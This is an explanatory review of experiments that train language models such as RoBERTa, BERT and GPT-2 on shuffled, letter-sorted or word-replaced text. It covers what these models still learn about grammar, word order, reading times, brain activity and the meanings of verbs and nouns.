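Accuracy overstates how well the shuffled models did. On sentences with one attractor, the natural model gave the correct verb form an average of 25 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, while the fully shuffled model gave it 0.08 points more. The shuffled model often gave both forms almost no probability, so a tiny difference decided the answer. In sentences like "the pilot the nurses admire laughs", the shuffled model was more accurate than the natural model (78.9 percent against 77.4), but its average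 margin was 0.15 points, compared with 13.8 for the natural model.

In the test sentences with four attractors, the correct verb was singular in 206 cases and plural in 51, so always choosing the singular would score 80 percent, the same as the frequency-sampled model. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated sentences until singular and plural were equally common, and the table uses these balanced scores. The frequency-sampled model still scored 76 percent on four attractors, which lifts its average above the shuffled model's.

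On the nonsense sentences from a 2018 study by Gulordava and colleagues, the model trained on natural sentences got 79.4 percent right when there was no attractor, while the model trained on shuffled sentences got 53.7 percent. Their overall averages are even because the shuffled model did better on sentences with two attractors, getting 81.5 percent right compared with 55.6 percent for the natural model. That group may contain as few as nine sentences, since every average reported for it is a multiple of 1/27, as three runs on nine sentences would give.

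A model trained on shuffled sentences may also score low on the direct tests partly because normal sentences are unfamiliar and it gets no fine-tuning to adapt to them. However, these tests don't involve a second learner that could supply the grammar itself.

Later work has given more reasons to be careful with probes. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used a different probe, called a structural probe, on the fully shuffled model that Sinha and colleagues had released. It applies only a linear map to the word representations, trained so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of grammatical links separating them. The predicted parse is the tree that joins all the words with the shortest total distance.

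In five natural models, the distance between linked words and the variety of head words (the words that others depend on) explained most of the differences in how well this probe recovered each kind of grammatical link. None of these results held for the shuffled model. On the parsing probes in the table, the same kind of model trailed the natural one by only 8 to 11 points, so how closely a shuffled model matches a natural one can depend heavily on the probe.

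Probes and direct tests also give different results for models trained on ordinary text. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, then tested whether models with better probe scores also did better on the BLiMP minimal pairs. They found no significant relation overall. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, the only exception was agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. The researchers distrust that result because a probe trained on a non-grammatical task could also predict scores on an individual test.

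Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether probes could find particular links, such as the one between a subject and its verb. On difficult test sets, the probe's success at finding the link matched the model's success on the minimal pair only 40 to 60 percent of the time. They conclude that direct tests are still a better guide to what a model can do. The models they compared may have probe scores too similar to show a clear relation with test performance, but the result makes it hard to treat a probe's ability to parse as evidence that a model trained on shuffled sentences has learned grammar.

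### Weak tests or less need for word order?

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the tests may be too weak to measure linguistic ability, in which case researchers need harder ones, or that earlier work may have overstated how much understanding depends on word order. On this second view, people understand sentences largely through what they know about the world, and a learner can pick up much of that knowledge from which words occur together. For example, if a sentence contains "dog", "chased" and "cat", a reader can guess that the dog did the chasing.

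The fine-tuning results support the first reading, at least for tasks that a model can do without ever seeing ordered text. They provide much less evidence about the second. A test set with few sentences like "the cat chased the dog" can't show whether understanding them requires word order. On PAWS, which clearly does require it, both models used the word order in the fine-tuning data.

The researchers also consider whether a shuffled model might reconstruct normal word order from the words alone. They answer that the model would recover the most likely order, whereas grammar concerns the actual order, and that poor results on direct tests suggest the models weren't reconstructing order accurately anyway. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, a 2022 reanalysis, raised a separate objection by finding information about word order in the shuffled models themselves.

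### Predicting reading times

Models trained on scrambled text have also succeeded at tests that don't score answers as right or wrong, such as predicting how long people look at each word as they read. Researchers base this prediction on the word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns it given the words before it. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly.

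For *Structure in Training Data Matters Less Than Expected*, a 2026 conference abstract, Škrjanec trained three versions of GPT-2-small on 13 million tokens of English: one on normal text, one on text with the words in each pair swapped, and one on completely shuffled sentences. Their perplexities on normal English were 104, 617 and 3,161. A perplexity of 3,161 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 3,161 equally likely words, so the model trained on completely shuffled sentences was very bad at predicting normal English.

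Surprisal values from the model trained on shuffled sentences still improved predictions of reading time on all four datasets tested. Three of these recorded eye movements, and in the fourth, readers revealed a text word by word. The model trained on natural text improved predictions most. The statistical model already included word length, frequency and position, so these alone can't explain the improvement. It may come from whether a word fits the topic. For example, "dog" is easy to read after "leash" and "park" in almost any arrangement.

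The model trained on swapped pairs was less reliable. It predicted English better than the fully shuffled model did, but it didn't significantly improve predictions for one of the eye-movement collections or for total reading time in another. This may be because swapping pairs teaches a model consistently wrong expectations about the next word, while a full shuffle leaves it with few expectations beyond the topic.

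Reading times from ordinary prose are a weak test of grammar because most of the sentences are easy to follow. Škrjanec notes that even surprisal from models trained on natural text underestimates how much complex constructions slow readers down. The abstract proposes testing the models trained on shuffled sentences on cases where local word statistics and grammar lead to different predictions.

### Scrambling the letters

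Letters can also be rearranged within words. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, started from the popular observation that people can read words with jumbled letters if the first and last stay in place. In one copy of Wikipedia, they sorted the inner letters of each longer word alphabetically, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". In another, they sorted all the letters in each word. They trained one small BERT on each copy and one on normal text.

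After 500,000 training steps, the average GLUE score was 0.712 for the model trained on normal text, 0.675 for the one trained on words with sorted inner letters, and 0.694 for the one trained on fully sorted words. With four times as much training, the inner-letter model rose to 0.709, while the fully sorted one stayed at 0.694. Sperduti and Moreo take this to mean that sorting inner letters only obscures information, while sorting all the letters destroys some. But they compared the longer runs with a normal model trained for only 500,000 steps, which might also have improved with more training.

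In a British corpus with about 1.1 million distinct words, sorting each word's inner letters made only 1,372 of them identical to another word, as with "form" and "from". Sorting all the letters raised that number to 13,904. Given the rest of the sentence in normal spelling, ordinary BERT picked the right word from the candidates about 97 percent of the time in both cases.

This experiment removes less information than its name suggests. BERT represents many common words as single tokens, so it has no direct access to their letters. If "person" always becomes "peorsn", the model learns a new token that appears in the same contexts. As Sperduti and Moreo acknowledge, the result is mostly about learning from context and has little to do with how people cope with misspellings. The words stay in order, so the model has the same opportunity to learn grammar from them.

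However, grammar scores fell. On CoLA, where a perfect score is 1, the normal model got 0.195, the inner-letter model 0.106 and the fully sorted one 0.072. Longer training never brought either sorted model up to the normal model's score. One reason may be that sorting breaks up regular endings. "Walking" and "talking" both end in "-ing", but with their inner letters sorted they become "waiklng" and "taiklng", which can't be divided into a stem and "-ing". Sperduti and Moreo did not test this explanation.

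### Word analogies

An analogy such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the United States" tests knowledge of facts more than grammar. Zhao and colleagues tested the released models from the 2021 experiment on 4,815 such analogies from the Wikidata database. A model got credit only if its first choice was right.

In English, the model trained on natural text got 19.3 percent right, and the one trained on fully shuffled text got 20.6 percent. The model trained on shuffled blocks of four did best, with 24.0 percent. The frequency-sampled model got 16.6 percent, the model without position embeddings got 15.1 percent, and random word vectors got 1.7 percent. Word order evidently contributes little here, but the frequency-sampled model's score is surprisingly high, given that it had almost no co-occurrence to learn from. Its corpus kept names whole, which may have helped.

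When asked to match a place to its country, the model trained on natural text scored 29.6 percent, the shuffled one 31.9 and the frequency-sampled one 16.2. When asked for the location of a headquarters, they scored 32.6, 45.3 and 25.3. On these questions, learning which words share a sentence helped substantially, but learning their order did not. This fits the task, since a sentence that mentions a company and a city links the two in any word order.

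Zhao and colleagues gave the same test to their six models, each trained on one fixed order of subject, verb and object, to see whether the variety of orders in natural text helps a model learn what words mean. In English, the six models scored between 30.0 and 30.8 percent, and a model trained on the same text in its natural order scored 30.1 percent. The best order differed between languages, and natural order usually ranked somewhere in the middle.

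### Predicting brain recordings

Researchers have also compared models trained on shuffled sentences with brain activity, usually recorded by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small regions of the brain. They fit a linear map between a model's representations of some sentences and recordings of people reading or hearing those sentences, then test the map on new material.

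In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) took a BERT model that had already learned from normal text and trained it on shuffled text for only 250 steps of 32 examples each. They then used brain recordings of eight people reading 384 sentences to predict the model's representation of each sentence. Training on words shuffled within paragraphs made these predictions significantly more accurate, while further training on normal text had mixed results.

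A structural probe recovered less and less grammar from the model as the shuffled training went on, though still more than from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector based on co-occurrence. Gauthier and Levy suggest that fMRI may be too slow to pick up grammatical processing, that a linear map may miss it, or that participants, who were only asked to think about each sentence, may have read superficially. For these reasons, they don't conclude that the brain ignores grammar. Since the model began with ordinary pretraining, the experiment can't show what a model learns from shuffled text alone.

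Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) came closer to a training-data ablation in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax*. They trained small GPT-2 models and GloVe from scratch on three versions of a collection of novels. The first was the full text, the second kept only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and the third replaced every word with a code for its part of speech, its inflection and the number of phrases ending there. For the content-word version, they also changed GPT-2 so that it could use how close words were to each other but not their positions.

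The recordings came from 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Models trained on content words and models trained on grammatical codes both predicted activity across the brain's language network, and each captured some activity that the other missed. For GPT-2, but not for GloVe, the model trained on the full text predicted activity in most of the brain better than the two restricted versions combined. This suggests that some of GPT-2's predictive power comes from combining words and grammar in context, which neither restricted corpus allows.

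Other studies scramble only the sentences given to a model already trained on normal text, so they don't test what a model could learn without word order. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) used GPT2-xl and brain recordings of ten people reading 627 sentences. It found that a sentence's content words mattered more than its word order or function words for predicting brain activity. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) similarly reports that scrambling the input weakens the match with fMRI recordings but doesn't remove it.

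The brain scores need careful interpretation. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* re-examines three sets of recordings and criticises the common practice of assigning data to training and test sets at random. Recordings made close together in time resemble each other, so a random split can put near-copies of the test data into the training set. Kauf and colleagues report using such a split. With better methods, a few simple features that don't require a model to have learned grammar (a word's position, the rate at which words arrive, and GloVe vectors) accounted for over 80 percent of the variation in brain activity that GPT2-XL explained.

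## Does shuffled text still carry information about word order?

A model can learn from shuffled sentences that token positions matter, even though the sentences reveal very little about English word order. Abdou, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and Søgaard showed this in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* by re-examining the models that Sinha and colleagues had released.

They gave the models ordinary English sentences, took the final-layer representations of two words in a sentence, and trained a linear classifier to tell which word came first. In a second test, they trained a linear probe to predict a word's position in the sentence. They tested the probe only on words absent from its training data, so it couldn't use the typical positions of particular words, such as the tendency of "the" to come early.

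| Model | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples | Predicting position (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 81.5 | 81.7 | 80.4 | 0.68 |
| Fully shuffled | 66.0 | 65.0 | 71.8 | 0.60 |
| No position embeddings | 50.4 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 0.03 |

The middle columns give the classifier's accuracy in percent, where 50 is chance. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position. With 10,000 examples, the classifier scored 72 percent for the shuffled model, 80 percent for the natural one, and 50 percent for the one without position embeddings. A next-word model without position embeddings would probably score above 50 percent, since Haviv and colleagues found that such models learn positions anyway.

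The test sentences were in normal order and each token came with its position embedding, so a model could do well just by carrying that embedding through to its last layer. The result therefore doesn't show that the shuffled model could put scrambled words back in order.

The orderly scale formed by the shuffled model's position embeddings is harder to explain. Abdou and colleagues compared every pair of embeddings and found that those for nearby positions were related in a regular way, much as in a model trained on natural text. If position had carried no information during training, the model would have had nothing from which to learn this pattern.

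### Three leaks

Abdou and colleagues traced the pattern to three sources of word-order information left in the shuffled text. To study them, they trained much smaller versions of RoBERTa on 100,000 sentences from books, each for 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

The first leak comes from shuffling words before splitting them into subwords. RoBERTa splits words the same way as GPT-2, so "bookshelf" becomes "books", "he" and "lf". Wherever the shuffle puts "bookshelf", the three pieces stay together and in order. A model can fill in a blanked-out "he" using the tokens on either side, which requires position embeddings that identify neighbours. Punctuation has the same effect, because the 2021 program moved "flowers." as one word, which the model then received as "flowers" followed by a full stop.

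To isolate this leak, the researchers trained one small model on text shuffled before it was split into subwords and another on text shuffled afterward. The first model's position embeddings showed regular bands like those of the full-size models, while the second model's did not. Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on every other, also differed between models. Even in its first layer, the full-size shuffled model tended to draw most on adjacent tokens, whereas the model without position embeddings spread its attention more evenly. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) similarly reports that, in recent models at test time, reordering the words of a reasoning text does far less damage than reordering its subwords.

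Shuffled text also leaks word order because some neighbouring words stay together by chance. In a plain shuffle of *n* different words, each adjacent pair has a 1 in *n* chance of staying together in order. If "old dog" is treated as a single word, the remaining *n* − 1 items can be arranged in (*n* − 1)! of the *n*! possible ways, and (*n* − 1)!/*n*! = 1/*n*. On average, a four-word sentence keeps a quarter of its adjacent pairs and a 25-word sentence keeps 4 percent. Abdou and colleagues argue that short sentences therefore strengthen the association between words that were originally adjacent.

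The same calculation limits how much a model can learn this way. Any pair of words from the sentence has the same 1 in *n* chance of appearing, including "dog old" and pairs that were never neighbours. After a plain shuffle, a model therefore can't tell the pairs that survived from the pairs the shuffle created.

But the 2021 shuffle wasn't plain, because no word could keep its place. Under this rule, every two-word sentence is simply reversed, so "Thank you." always becomes "you. Thank". A three-word sentence has two permitted arrangements. "Dogs chase cats" becomes either "chase cats dogs" or "cats dogs chase", each of which keeps one of the two original pairs and reverses neither. Counting the permitted arrangements of longer sentences gives the average chance that a neighbouring pair ends up side by side:

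| Words in sentence | Plain shuffle, either order | No word keeps its place, original order | No word keeps its place, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% | 26% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| 6 | 17% | 19% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 10% |

From three words up, the rule favours the original order, but by ten words the advantage is only about one percentage point. A model trained on billions of words might still pick up such a small difference. Abdou and colleagues counted the surviving pairs in 50,000 sentences, rather than training a small model to find out, and found more after shuffling words than after shuffling subwords. However, they counted pairs of subwords, so the higher figure includes pairs inside words, which belong to the first leak.

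The third leak comes from a link between word choice and sentence length. For example, "thank" often occurs in very short sentences. Only sentences with at least 30 tokens have a token at position 30, so words that are more common in long sentences are also more common at position 30 than at position 3. But positions 30 and 31 have nearly the same mix of words. A model can use these differences to learn which positions are close together, even if the order within each sentence is completely random.

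Researchers used two small models to test whether a link between words and sentence length can produce a pattern in position embeddings. For the first model, they removed any such link by shuffling tokens across the whole corpus while keeping the original sentence lengths. Its position embeddings showed no pattern. For the second, they divided the vocabulary into two halves of about equal total frequency, then drew 80 percent of the tokens in short sentences from one half and 80 percent of the tokens in long sentences from the other. This model's position embeddings did show a pattern, even though the sentences were random strings with no original word order.

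The 80–20 split is an artificial link between words and sentence length, so the experiment shows that the leak can exist but not how large it is in English. The leak may also have been weaker in the full-size models, because RoBERTa usually trains on stretches of text that hold many sentences, where position 30 can fall anywhere in a sentence.

The 2021 shuffle also applied the same reordering to most sentences of equal length, but the check with varied seeds suggests that the models gained little from this.

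### Tests that depend more on word order

On GLUE, the model trained on fully shuffled text scored within a few points of the one trained on natural text. Abdou and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on harder tasks, most from SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the three tasks marked F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrong answers.

| Task | Natural | Blocks of four shuffled | Fully shuffled | No position embeddings |
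|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a cause or effect (COPA) | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| Questions on a paragraph (MultiRC, F1) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Same sense of a word? (WiC) | 67.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| Is the writer committed to a claim? (CommitmentBank, F1) | 88.2 | 87.9 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| Fill in a missing name (ReCoRD, F1) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
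| Winograd schemas | 73.5 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

On the first two tasks, the model trained on fully shuffled text scored less than two points below the model trained on natural text. On the other six, it scored 8 points lower on average, and the largest gap was 12.4 points on ReCoRD.

A Winograd schema tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," the reader has to know that Sid did the explaining to work out that "he" is Sid. Swapping "Sid" and "Mark" changes the answer but not the words, so the words without their order aren't enough to determine it. On these schemas, the shuffled model did no better than the model without position embeddings, which suggests that neither had learned much that helped.

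WinoGrande is a larger collection of similar problems. Its creators used an algorithm to filter out examples that a model could solve through shortcuts, and ReCoRD was filtered too. If guessing scores 50 percent on WinoGrande, the natural model beat guessing by 12.9 points and the shuffled model by 5.7, so shuffling removed more than half of the gain. On film reviews, it removed little more than a quarter of what pretraining added. This supports Sinha and colleagues' first reading, that many standard tests were too weak to reveal what a model had lost.

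Abdou and colleagues conclude that these tasks often require more knowledge of word order than fine-tuning can provide. Their scores show that fine-tuning on each task's own examples didn't provide enough, but a larger set of ordered examples, which they didn't test, might have.

### What the reanalysis changes

The 2021 scores are still valid, and a high GLUE score remains weak evidence that a model learned grammar in pretraining. The leaks contain too little information about English word order to explain most of the shuffled model's success. For example, the order of the pieces "books", "he" and "lf" in "bookshelf" doesn't help a model find the subject of a verb.

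Sinha and colleagues attributed the shuffled model's success largely to co-occurrence, but the reanalysis shows that the model had also learned to use position embeddings, which makes it more than a bag of words. That could help explain why it did so much better than the model without position embeddings. It began fine-tuning already able to tell which tokens were neighbours, and could then learn from the examples how English uses word order.

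An experiment on the model without position embeddings supports this explanation. Abdou and colleagues gave it new, random position embeddings just before fine-tuning and let it learn them on five GLUE tasks. Its scores improved on only one task, where random noise also produced a slight gain. Models evidently need far more text than these tasks provide to learn to use positions, and the shuffled model had already learned to do so in pretraining.

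The shuffled model captured mostly local information about word order. When Abdou and colleagues used a probe to find grammatical links between words, the shuffled model came closest to the natural one on links between adjacent words. For the model without position embeddings, the gap with the natural model grew almost steadily with distance. Short links may therefore explain part of the parsing scores in the 2021 study, since a model can find some of them by favouring neighbouring words.

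### Guessing the order from the words

Even a perfect shuffle keeps the same words, and anyone who knows English can often work out their original order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* measured how often this is possible, using a program that starts with a random arrangement, cuts it in three to five places and rearranges the pieces. The program keeps the new arrangement if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability, and repeats this until 128 rounds pass without improvement.

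The program did well on short sentences. For Wikipedia sentences of five to nine words without punctuation, its output had a BLEU score of 0.77 against the original order. The score fell to 0.52 for sentences of 20 to 29 words and 0.31 for those of 40 to 49. Three people compared 250 of the program's outputs with the originals. For sentences under 20 words, they judged more than half to have the same or a similar meaning.

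In another experiment, GPT-2 received passages in which only the last seven tokens were out of order. Of the 5,040 possible orders, GPT-2 gave the true one the highest probability 83 percent of the time. The earlier part of each passage, still in order, helped narrow down the options. The passages also came from a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, so the model may have memorized some of them.

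Whitammer and colleagues then used the program to repair shuffled test sentences for a BERT model fine-tuned on normal ones. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 83.7 percent on the original sentences, 65.5 on shuffled ones and 79.4 on repaired ones. On CoLA, the grammar task, its scores were 58.2, 0.4 and 39.2. Many CoLA sentences are ungrammatical to begin with, so the most probable word order is often not the one BERT has to judge.

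The program's mistakes show what can't be recovered from the words alone. Given the words of "The mouse chases the cat", it produced "The cat chases the mouse". It also turned a bet in which the winner owes the loser 50 dollars into one in which the loser pays the winner.

GPT-2 could make these guesses because it had learned English from ordered text. A model trained only on perfectly shuffled sentences could learn that dogs tend to chase cats, but not that English puts the chaser first. If a language were identical to English except that every sentence ran backwards, a plain shuffle would make a corpus in that language statistically indistinguishable from a shuffled English one, so no learner could tell which language the text came from.

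An experiment by Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, fits this argument. They tested masked-word models on an artificial language generated by a grammar with known probabilities, so they could calculate the best possible predictions for a blanked-out word with and without knowing the order of the other words. A model with position embeddings came close to the best predictions possible with word order, while a model without them came close to the best predictions possible without it. The second model had therefore not reconstructed the order from co-occurrence.

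When Lasri and colleagues blanked out only one word, the two sets of predictions were almost the same. The more words they blanked out, the more the predictions differed. How much a model gains from word order can therefore depend on how many words are missing during training. The artificial language had a fixed word order, though, so the effect may differ in languages with freer order.

A model trained on scrambled text can learn to restore word order if it is also shown the original sentences. Mohammadi and colleagues took the GPT-2 models that Kallini and colleagues had trained on altered English and fine-tuned them on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original sentences. The model trained on fully shuffled sentences exactly restored about 23 percent of those from transcribed speech, which averaged about 12 words, and about 1 percent of those from books, which averaged over 40.

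Longer sentences were easier to restore when the shuffle preserved some word order. After shuffling within windows of three tokens, the exact restoration rate was 17 percent for the speech and 25 percent for the books, which have longer sentences. After a full shuffle, longer sentences were harder to restore because the extra words gave the model more chances to make mistakes. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the resulting text as fluent but unfaithful. "Fluent" may be an overstatement, since ordinary GPT-2 gave the restored text a perplexity of 1,398, compared with 129 for the originals.

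Scrambled sentences often have several valid orders, so exact restoration is a harsh measure. Kang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* by testing 12 recent models on scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. No model restored more than about 31 percent of them without first writing out its reasoning, but one restored 62 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first.

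In ordinary text, the words in a sentence usually indicate their order, but the exceptions are important for testing grammar. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn’t care about word order*, found that BERT's early layers mainly represent the words, while in later layers word order becomes crucial for nouns in atypical roles, such as a mouse that chases a cat.

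## Do models learn word meanings from word order or from co-occurring words?

Small language models seem to need word order more for learning verbs and co-occurring words more for learning nouns. Zhu and colleagues found this by removing each kind of information in turn. Most shuffling experiments remove only word order, so they can't be used to compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing co-occurring words.

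The question comes from research on children. A child may learn "cat" by noticing that people say it when a cat is around, but this works less well for verbs. A parent may say "Let's see if Granny's home!" while reaching for the phone. "Chase" and "flee" can describe the same event, and knowing can't be observed directly. In 1990, the psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed that children also learn verbs from the kinds of sentences they appear in, an idea called syntactic bootstrapping. A whole clause can follow "see", as in "see if Granny's home", which suggests that the verb can describe what someone thinks or finds out.

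The structure of a sentence can help a learner guess what a new verb means. In "Abigail gorps Betty", Abigail is probably doing something to Betty, whereas in "Abigail and Betty gorp", they are more likely both doing the same thing. In a 1990 study by Naigles, children aged about two linked new verbs in the first kind of sentence to actions like pushing someone into a squat, and new verbs in the second kind to actions like waving an arm.

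### What people can guess

Gillette and colleagues also compared verbs with nouns, using silent video alone. They showed clips to 84 students, with a beep whenever the mother said the hidden word. After six beeps, the students correctly guessed 45 percent of the nouns but only 15 percent of the verbs. Nobody guessed "know", "think", "like" or five other verbs.

Another 60 students then rated how easily each word brought an image to mind. These ratings predicted the guesses so well that knowing whether a word was a noun or a verb did not improve the prediction. Verbs were harder mainly because many of the verbs that mothers use most have meanings that can't be seen on video.

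The researchers tested clues from the mothers' sentences only for verbs. Students correctly guessed about half of the verbs from the nonsense sentences, compared with 29 percent from the video and a list of the nouns. With the nonsense sentences, they guessed nearly all the mental verbs but only 40 percent of the others. When the researchers put the real nouns back into the sentences, students guessed 75 percent of the verbs without any video.

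These results led Zhu and colleagues to expect that models would depend more on word order for verbs, especially mental verbs. The human evidence is less relevant to their prediction about nouns, because students found nouns easier to identify from a scene, while a model trained on text has only other words to learn from.

### Two opposed ablations

Zhu and colleagues trained a small version of RoBERTa, with eight layers, and the smallest GPT-2, with twelve, on about 10 million tokens of speech to children. They trained five copies of each model on each corpus and averaged the scores.

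The researchers used the same shuffled corpus for verbs and nouns, but made a separate replacement corpus for each. For verbs, they kept the main verb and replaced the other content words, including any other verbs. For nouns, they kept one randomly chosen noun in each sentence and replaced the other nouns, along with the verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For example, when the noun kept was "supper", "You can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can say your supper when it's trapped".

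RoBERTa had to fill in a missing verb in each of 109,984 normal sentences. In "Can you ___ me more?", only "tell" counted as correct. A model guessing at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would almost never be right.

For GPT-2, the researchers made minimal pairs by replacing a sentence's main verb with each of five other verbs of similar frequency. They used only sentences of more than ten words, because almost any verb fits a short one like "push it". The noun tests worked the same way.

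Both kinds of model gave the same ranking:

| Words tested | Most accurate | Second | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | Natural model | Co-occurring words replaced | Word order removed |
| Nouns | Natural model | Word order removed | Co-occurring words replaced |

The researchers also compared six mental verbs, such as "want" and "think", with 13 physical ones, such as "push" and "eat". Shuffling lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 9 points on the mental verbs and 5 points on the physical ones. RoBERTa also lost significantly more on mental verbs. But the statistical test assumed that shuffling affects all verbs of the same type equally. With thousands of test sentences, even a small difference between these two groups of verbs can be significant, but that doesn't show that other mental verbs would behave the same way.

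Replacing the co-occurring words had a different effect. RoBERTa's performance dropped more on physical verbs than on mental ones, while GPT-2 showed no significant difference between the two. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models may differ because they were trained on different tasks. Physical verbs may also depend more on the replaced words; for example, "eat" often appears with food names.

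The replacement corpus probably kept a clue to mental verbs, because Zhu and colleagues don't list pronouns among the words they replaced. Laakso and Smith (2007) found in *Pronouns and verbs in adult speech to children* that the pronouns used with a verb could help a learner tell whether the verb is physical or psychological.

Keeping noun phrases whole during the shuffle made no clear difference to verb learning, although Zhu and colleagues had expected it to help. It did help with nouns, probably because a word like "happy" makes "birthday" easier to predict.

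This is only weak evidence that the number of noun phrases doesn't matter for learning verbs, because the two kinds of shuffle may barely differ on speech to children. Massari et al. (2026), in *He really dased the cat to the boy?*, describe a similar uncertainty about toddlers, who may match the number of nouns to the number of participants in an event or use each noun's position. Shuffling keeps the number of nouns but scrambles their positions, so the number alone evidently wasn't enough for the models to learn verbs as well as they did from ordered text.

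### Does shuffling simply remove more information?

Shuffling hurt verbs more than replacing words did, but it hurt nouns less. Zhu and colleagues raise the objection that shuffling may have hurt verbs more only because it removes more information, and they answer it with the noun results. If that were the reason, shuffling should have hurt nouns more too.

This answer is incomplete because the two comparisons share only the shuffled corpus. The replacement corpus for nouns changes different words from the one for verbs and may be harsher. For "supper", it removes "eat", probably the most useful word in the sentence. It also puts other nouns into contexts where they don't belong, which gives the model false evidence about nouns, the kind of word being tested. Replacement could therefore remove less information than shuffling in the verb experiment and more in the noun experiment.

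The comparison of mental and physical verbs avoids this problem because it uses the same models and corpora for both. In RoBERTa, shuffling harmed mental verbs more, and replacement harmed physical verbs more. A difference in the amount of information removed wouldn't explain why the two changes affected different verbs. The evidence is limited, though, because the extra loss on mental verbs was small and GPT-2 didn't show the larger effect of replacement on physical verbs.

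Researchers can also test the objection by varying how much they replace. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) repeated the verb experiment with GPT-2 on four kinds of English, using 10 million training tokens of each. They tested each model on minimal pairs made from 10- to 30-token sentences of the kind it was trained on. The table shows how much accuracy fell after shuffling.

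| Training text | Average sentence length | Words replaced | Points lost after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 4.55 | 10.3% | 13.0 |
| Conversation between adults | 9.31 | 11.3% | 12.5 |
| Wikipedia | 20.34 | 26.3% | 14.2 |
| Other written English | 20.40 | 24.2% | 16.2 |

Replacing words did more damage in the corpora with longer sentences, where it changed about five words per sentence, compared with about half a word in speech to children. But it always did less damage than shuffling, so the verb result doesn't depend on the small number of replacements in speech to children. Even in the written corpora, though, about three quarters of the words stayed the same, so the two changes may not have removed equal amounts of information.

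The loss from shuffling also grew little with sentence length. Five different words can be arranged in 120 orders and 20 in about 2.4 quintillion, but the losses ranged only from 12.5 to 16.2 points. This suggests that the amount of order removed doesn't predict the loss well, although each model had a different set of test sentences. Padovani and colleagues didn't repeat the noun experiment, so the evidence for the reversal comes only from Zhu and colleagues.

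Both changes are weaker than they sound because the sentences are so short, averaging only about 3.3 tokens in the original experiment. A one-word sentence can't be shuffled, and shuffling a slightly longer one often leaves word pairs intact. If Zhu and colleagues used the same seed for every sentence, as Sinha and colleagues did, a model could also have learned to undo some of the shuffling. Padovani and colleagues' version of replacement changed an average of only 0.5 words per sentence, so at least half of the child-directed sentences stayed the same.

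Replacing words can also damage what a model learns about structure. When Zhu and colleagues replaced a secondary verb, the new verb might not fit the sentence, as if "I think he slept" had become "I think he put". Co-occurrence may also help models learn grammar, as Hobbs and McCoy showed with artificial sentences. They have preliminary evidence that speech to children has the moderate variability that helped their models. If replacing words also harms grammar learning, it is more striking that it still harmed verb learning less than shuffling did.

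However, the replacement corpora kept function words such as "the", "to" and "if" in place, and these are strong clues to structure. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained GPT-2 on several altered versions of Wikipedia. The model trained without function words did worst on tests of grammar. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much function words contribute to learning verbs.

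### Do the tests measure meaning?

Both tests treat predicting a word as evidence of knowing what it means. Zhu and colleagues defend this by arguing that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, and by noting that Gillette and colleagues also judged people by whether they could identify a missing word. But the students in that study already knew the meanings of the words they were trying to guess. A model could learn that "tell" often comes before "me" without learning much about what "tell" means.

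The verb test may also favour word order because some of its wrong answers are ungrammatical. One test sentence begins "if you don't want a new mother", and the alternatives to "want" include "listen". You can't "listen a new mother", so a model can reject "listen" by knowing which verbs take an object, and shuffling obscures that kind of information.

In the noun example, the original sentence is "I'll buy you one down the beach for ten cents", and the alternatives to "beach" include "wave", "motor" and "turkey". These alternatives, by contrast, all fit the grammar, so a model can reject them only by knowing which words go together. If these examples are typical, the reversal may partly reflect what the two tests require rather than how models learn the meanings of verbs and nouns.

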